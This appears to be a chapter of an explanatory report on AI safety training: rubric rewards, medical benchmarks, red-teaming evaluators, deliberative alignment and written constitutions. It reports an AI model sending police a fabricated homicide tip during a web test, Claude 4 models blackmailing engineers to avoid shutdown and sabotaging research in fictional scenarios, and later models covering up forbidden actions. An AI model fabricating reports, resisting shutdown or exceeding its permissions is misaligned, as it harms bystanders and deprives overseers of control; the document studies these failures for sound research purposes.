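In a less dramatic case, the harm depended largely on where the text ended up. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an automated test that had it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from Anthropic's October report on the incident. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

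The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

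As a chatbot reply, the message would look like a polite offer of help. A judge comparing it with a slightly different version would have no reason to call either harmful unless they knew that the witness did not exist and that the message was going to the police.

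## Do rubrics and written principles escape the problem?

A judge comparing two versions of the false police tip might have found nothing wrong with either, but could have failed both if told to check for invented facts. Developers increasingly use this kind of judgment. Some score each reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached. Others write longer statements of principle and train the model directly on those.

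### Adding up the points

A grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Good content earns points and harmful content may lose them:

score = points for the criteria that the reply meets / total points

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a man has a dangerous excess of acid in his blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer is only about 150.

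In an invented example, Reply A applies the formula correctly to the patient's data, notes that his condition calls for careful treatment, and then recommends giving all 780. Reply B says only that doctors should give about 150 at first, because rapid correction could cause complications.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
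| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower safe dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results accurately | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Says that the test results call for careful treatment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risks | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 9 |

The two replies tie, even though reply A recommends about five times the safe dose. The rubric penalises this mistake by only 1 point, compared with 22 points for good content.

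For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these points with four standard weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, B scores 49% and A scores 38%. But if a lenient grader also gives A credit for showing its calculation, A wins with 51%.

Any weighted sum has this weakness, as DeepMind's did for Sparrow. A developer can make the penalty larger than all the positive points together, or give one criterion a veto:

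reward = weighted sum × (0 if the reply breaks the critical rule, 1 if it does not)

Reply A would then score 0, however good its arithmetic. OpenAI's safe-completion training works similarly, because it multiplies the helpfulness score by the safety score. A veto makes the grader's mistakes more harmful, since one false alarm removes all the reward for an excellent reply. It also treats everything it forbids as equally bad, so it suits a short list of serious harms better than a long list of faults.

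### Physicians write the criteria

The best-known rubric test in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, most of which apply to only one conversation each. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria it used described content an answer should avoid.

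Unlike comparisons, criteria like these can catch faults that two replies share. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models with rubrics, lists one such fault, failing to mention warning signs that call for emergency care.

Scoring replies individually also lets a developer look at the worst ones. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models' average HealthBench scores doubled within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average. The models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. These results are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

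### How often do graders and physicians agree?

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment recorded whether a reply met one of 34 criteria that many conversations share. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 score of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their judgments but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

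Results from a Japanese version of the test are slightly less favourable. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians judged each reply in a set from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, for a kappa of 0.51. Their differences did not cancel out when the points were added up, and the two totals for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect reply scores 1. On a small set of the original English cases, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

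These figures are higher than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the HH workers. But physicians answering narrow questions in their own field should agree more often than crowdworkers answering a vague one, so the difference is weak evidence about rubrics themselves.

Little of the disagreement arises because some physicians are stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. So physicians, too, may picture different patients when they read the same question, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained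 only about 3% of the variation. Physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases involving emergency referrals, where a wrong answer can be especially dangerous, and in 19.2% of cases involving how much uncertainty a reply should express.

### From test to training signal

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They had GPT-4o and o3-mini write criteria for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by reference answers. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 replies to each question, and GPT-4o mini graded them. In the version that worked best overall, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which avoids fixed weights but makes it harder to see where a score came from.

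In a separate experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 conversations that they had held back:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
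| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly beat a bare score. Some of this gain may come from training for the format, since HealthBench uses rubrics. But models trained on science rubrics also did better on multiple-choice science questions. None of the alternatives was a reward model trained on comparisons, so the study does not show that rubrics work better than pairwise comparisons.

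The most troubling result for harm avoidance is that removing the pitfalls, the criteria that describe mistakes to avoid, left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models write poor pitfall criteria, because anticipating the most serious mistakes takes human intuition and expertise. The pitfalls could also have prevented a few very bad replies without noticeably changing the average score.

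Rubrics may work best alongside other checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys later research and describes a system that rewards correct answers where a computer can check them and uses rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

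### Passing the test without being safer

A model trained on a checklist can learn to produce whatever earns points. If many criteria reward advice to see a doctor, one stock sentence at the end of every reply will raise the score. *Does the Citation Matter?* guarded against this by repeating its analysis without the criteria about seeking care. Graders can also be biased, so *JHealthBench-L* planned to report a second grader's ranking whenever the main grader and a tested model came from the same developer.

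Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *Positive Alignment* that a system can satisfy an ever longer list of constraints and still flatter its users or state falsehoods with confidence. Developers then deal with each new failure separately, sometimes after it has already hurt someone.

The clearest evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and the researchers tried to correct this. Training on thousands of similar dilemmas brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations unlike the training examples, that model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. The researchers warn that such training can make a fault harder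 to detect without doing much to remove it. The experiment did not use rubrics, but a model trained on a fixed list of safety criteria could go wrong in the same way, and its rubric score would not reveal the problem.

### Eight verdicts on the same replies

Absolute judgments need a definition of harm, and safety researchers rarely write one. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

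To find out how much this matters, the researchers applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same replies from two older Llama models. One researcher labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand, following a written guideline. By these labels, attempts to get a harmful reply succeeded 4.2% of the time for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, which sounds reassuring, but nearly all of those were replies that every evaluator considered harmless. Of the 48 replies that the human annotator counted as harmful, the evaluators disagreed about 39. Four of the evaluators made these errors, as measured against the human labels:

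| Evaluator | Harmful replies missed, out of 48 | Other replies flagged, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 replies and humans flagged 48, but only 13 replies were in both sets. Two evaluators can therefore produce similar success rates while disagreeing about most of the replies they flag as harmful.

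Which model looked weaker also depended on the evaluator. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2's rate at 4.4% and Llama 3's at 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench difference could be due to chance, and the human labels showed little difference between the models.

Some of the disagreement came from differing ideas of harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others treated it as a parody. Some came from error, as when OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The rest came from where the cut-off was set. On one evaluator's five-point scale, counting every score of 3 or more as harmful gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

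Wan and colleagues used one annotator, who could judge whether code would work but could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. They therefore do not treat the labels as the truth. They also did not test pairwise comparisons, where judges with different cut-offs might have agreed more often.

The evaluators did agree when differences were large. All eight agreed on which of two red-teaming methods succeeded more often, with gaps of 58 to 91 percentage points. The evaluator that best matched the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81, was a language model given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Writing the standard down seems to help, although this evaluator may have done well partly because its criteria resembled the annotator's.

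### Giving the policy to the model

With a rubric, the written standard stays with the grader. The trained model sees only the scores and has to work out the standard from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out to teach the model the standard itself, using models that reason in writing before they answer:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
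2. It adds the relevant part of its safety policy to each of a set of prompts, and the model writes replies whose reasoning refers to that policy.
3. A reward model that can also read the policy removes the poor examples.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the remaining reasoning and replies, so the model has to recall the policy for itself.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model supplying the score.

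This method doesn't require people to label replies. OpenAI contrasts it with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, which used written principles to choose between two replies but didn't give the final model the text of those principles.

The first model in the series, o1, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and answered more of XSTest's safe questions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy, because o1 also reasoned at length before answering and GPT-4o did not. Learning a policy also does not guarantee that a model will follow it well, since o3, a later model in the series, still supplied the firing circuit.

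### From rules to values

Anthropic's current constitution is very different from the short list of principles the company used in 2022. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. It is about 20,000 words long and is used in both supervised training and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode about it (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the aim is to teach the model how to think, not just what to do.

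The constitution leaves most decisions to the model's judgment but includes a few absolute prohibitions. As written, these work like the veto in a rubric, since no benefit to the user can outweigh them. Whether they work that way in practice depends on the training, because a reward that lets helpfulness make up for a violation would teach the model that the prohibitions can be outweighed.

OpenAI made a similar move in October 2026 when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The guidance is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)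 describes minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, whereas two years earlier it had been rewarding models for including a short apology.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version broadly similar to the old one, which he thought was solid. His main criticism is that several principles would support the same answer in many of the new examples, so the examples do not show what to do in a hard case. Easy pairwise comparisons have the same limitation, because if any sensible standard would favour the same reply, the choice gives little evidence of which standard to apply when standards conflict.

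### Do reasons carry over to new situations?

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from reasons than from examples of good behaviour. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in fictional dilemmas:

| Additional training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
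| Similar dilemmas in which the model does nothing wrong | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises users on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice conversations used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas and were much less similar to the test. The model trained on them also did better in a separate automated audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%.

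The researchers also tried selecting training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even worse than having a language model check that the assistant had not taken the harmful option. The researchers believe the preference model was poor at judging behaviour in these situations. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness had come from ordinary chats without tools, so the failure may be due more to what that data covered than to the use of comparisons.

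In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also tested a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI, with less encouraging results. On realistic chat and agent tests, the model scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that a written description of good behaviour is not enough by itself.

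Anthropic's interpretability team is cautious too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over much better than other training. They tested older models in a few fictional scenarios, while Lindsey was writing after newer models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say that a score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

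Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, a model's written discussion of a safety policy will become weaker evidence of how it reached its decision.

### Comparisons inside the new methods

Training with rubrics still involves comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues checked their graders by counting how often each grader scored a practitioner-approved answer above a deliberately altered version of it. A grader could pass this pairwise test while scoring both answers far too high.

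Comparisons also return during reinforcement learning. Gunjal and colleagues used a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization, which measures each reply against the others written for the same prompt:

training signal = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Adding the same number to every reward has no effect on training, so the zero point that an absolute score supplied is lost again. If all 16 replies are dangerous but a few earn extra points for clarity, training makes those few more likely.

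The division discards severity as well. Suppose that 15 replies score 1 and the last scores 0 because it is rude. The rude reply's training signal is about −3.9. If that reply instead contained a bomb recipe and scored −100, its signal would still be about −3.9. Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division, which preserves the size of the penalty. A veto that gives every dangerous reply a score of exactly 0 solves the other problem, because when all 16 replies are dangerous, they score the same and training does not favour any of them.

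### Who holds the pen?

OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets its boundaries. Developers can direct OpenAI's models within those boundaries, and users can direct them within the limits that remain. Anthropic's constitution names five employees as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and acknowledges reviewers from outside the company. Both companies publish their documents, but each decides whether to act on criticism such as Mowshowitz's.

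Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want users and communities to make more of these decisions. They propose many centres of oversight instead of a single institution. A user could then choose a system that follows instructions closely or one that holds them to their own long-term goals. They also reject the idea that a system should satisfy every preference, appropriate or not, so someone would still have to set limits.

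Expertise does not settle the question in medical rubrics either. HealthBench drew on physicians with experience in many countries, but researchers in Japan still had clinicians review a version adapted to local conditions. *ClinConsensus* counts a reply as faulty if it does not fit Chinese guidelines, regulations or access to care.

When a language model writes the rubric, no person may have decided how much each criterion should count. In the bicarbonate example, the model that generated the criteria set the 1-point penalty for ignoring the danger of a full dose. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset contains more than 20,000 such rubrics, far too many for a small team to check line by line.
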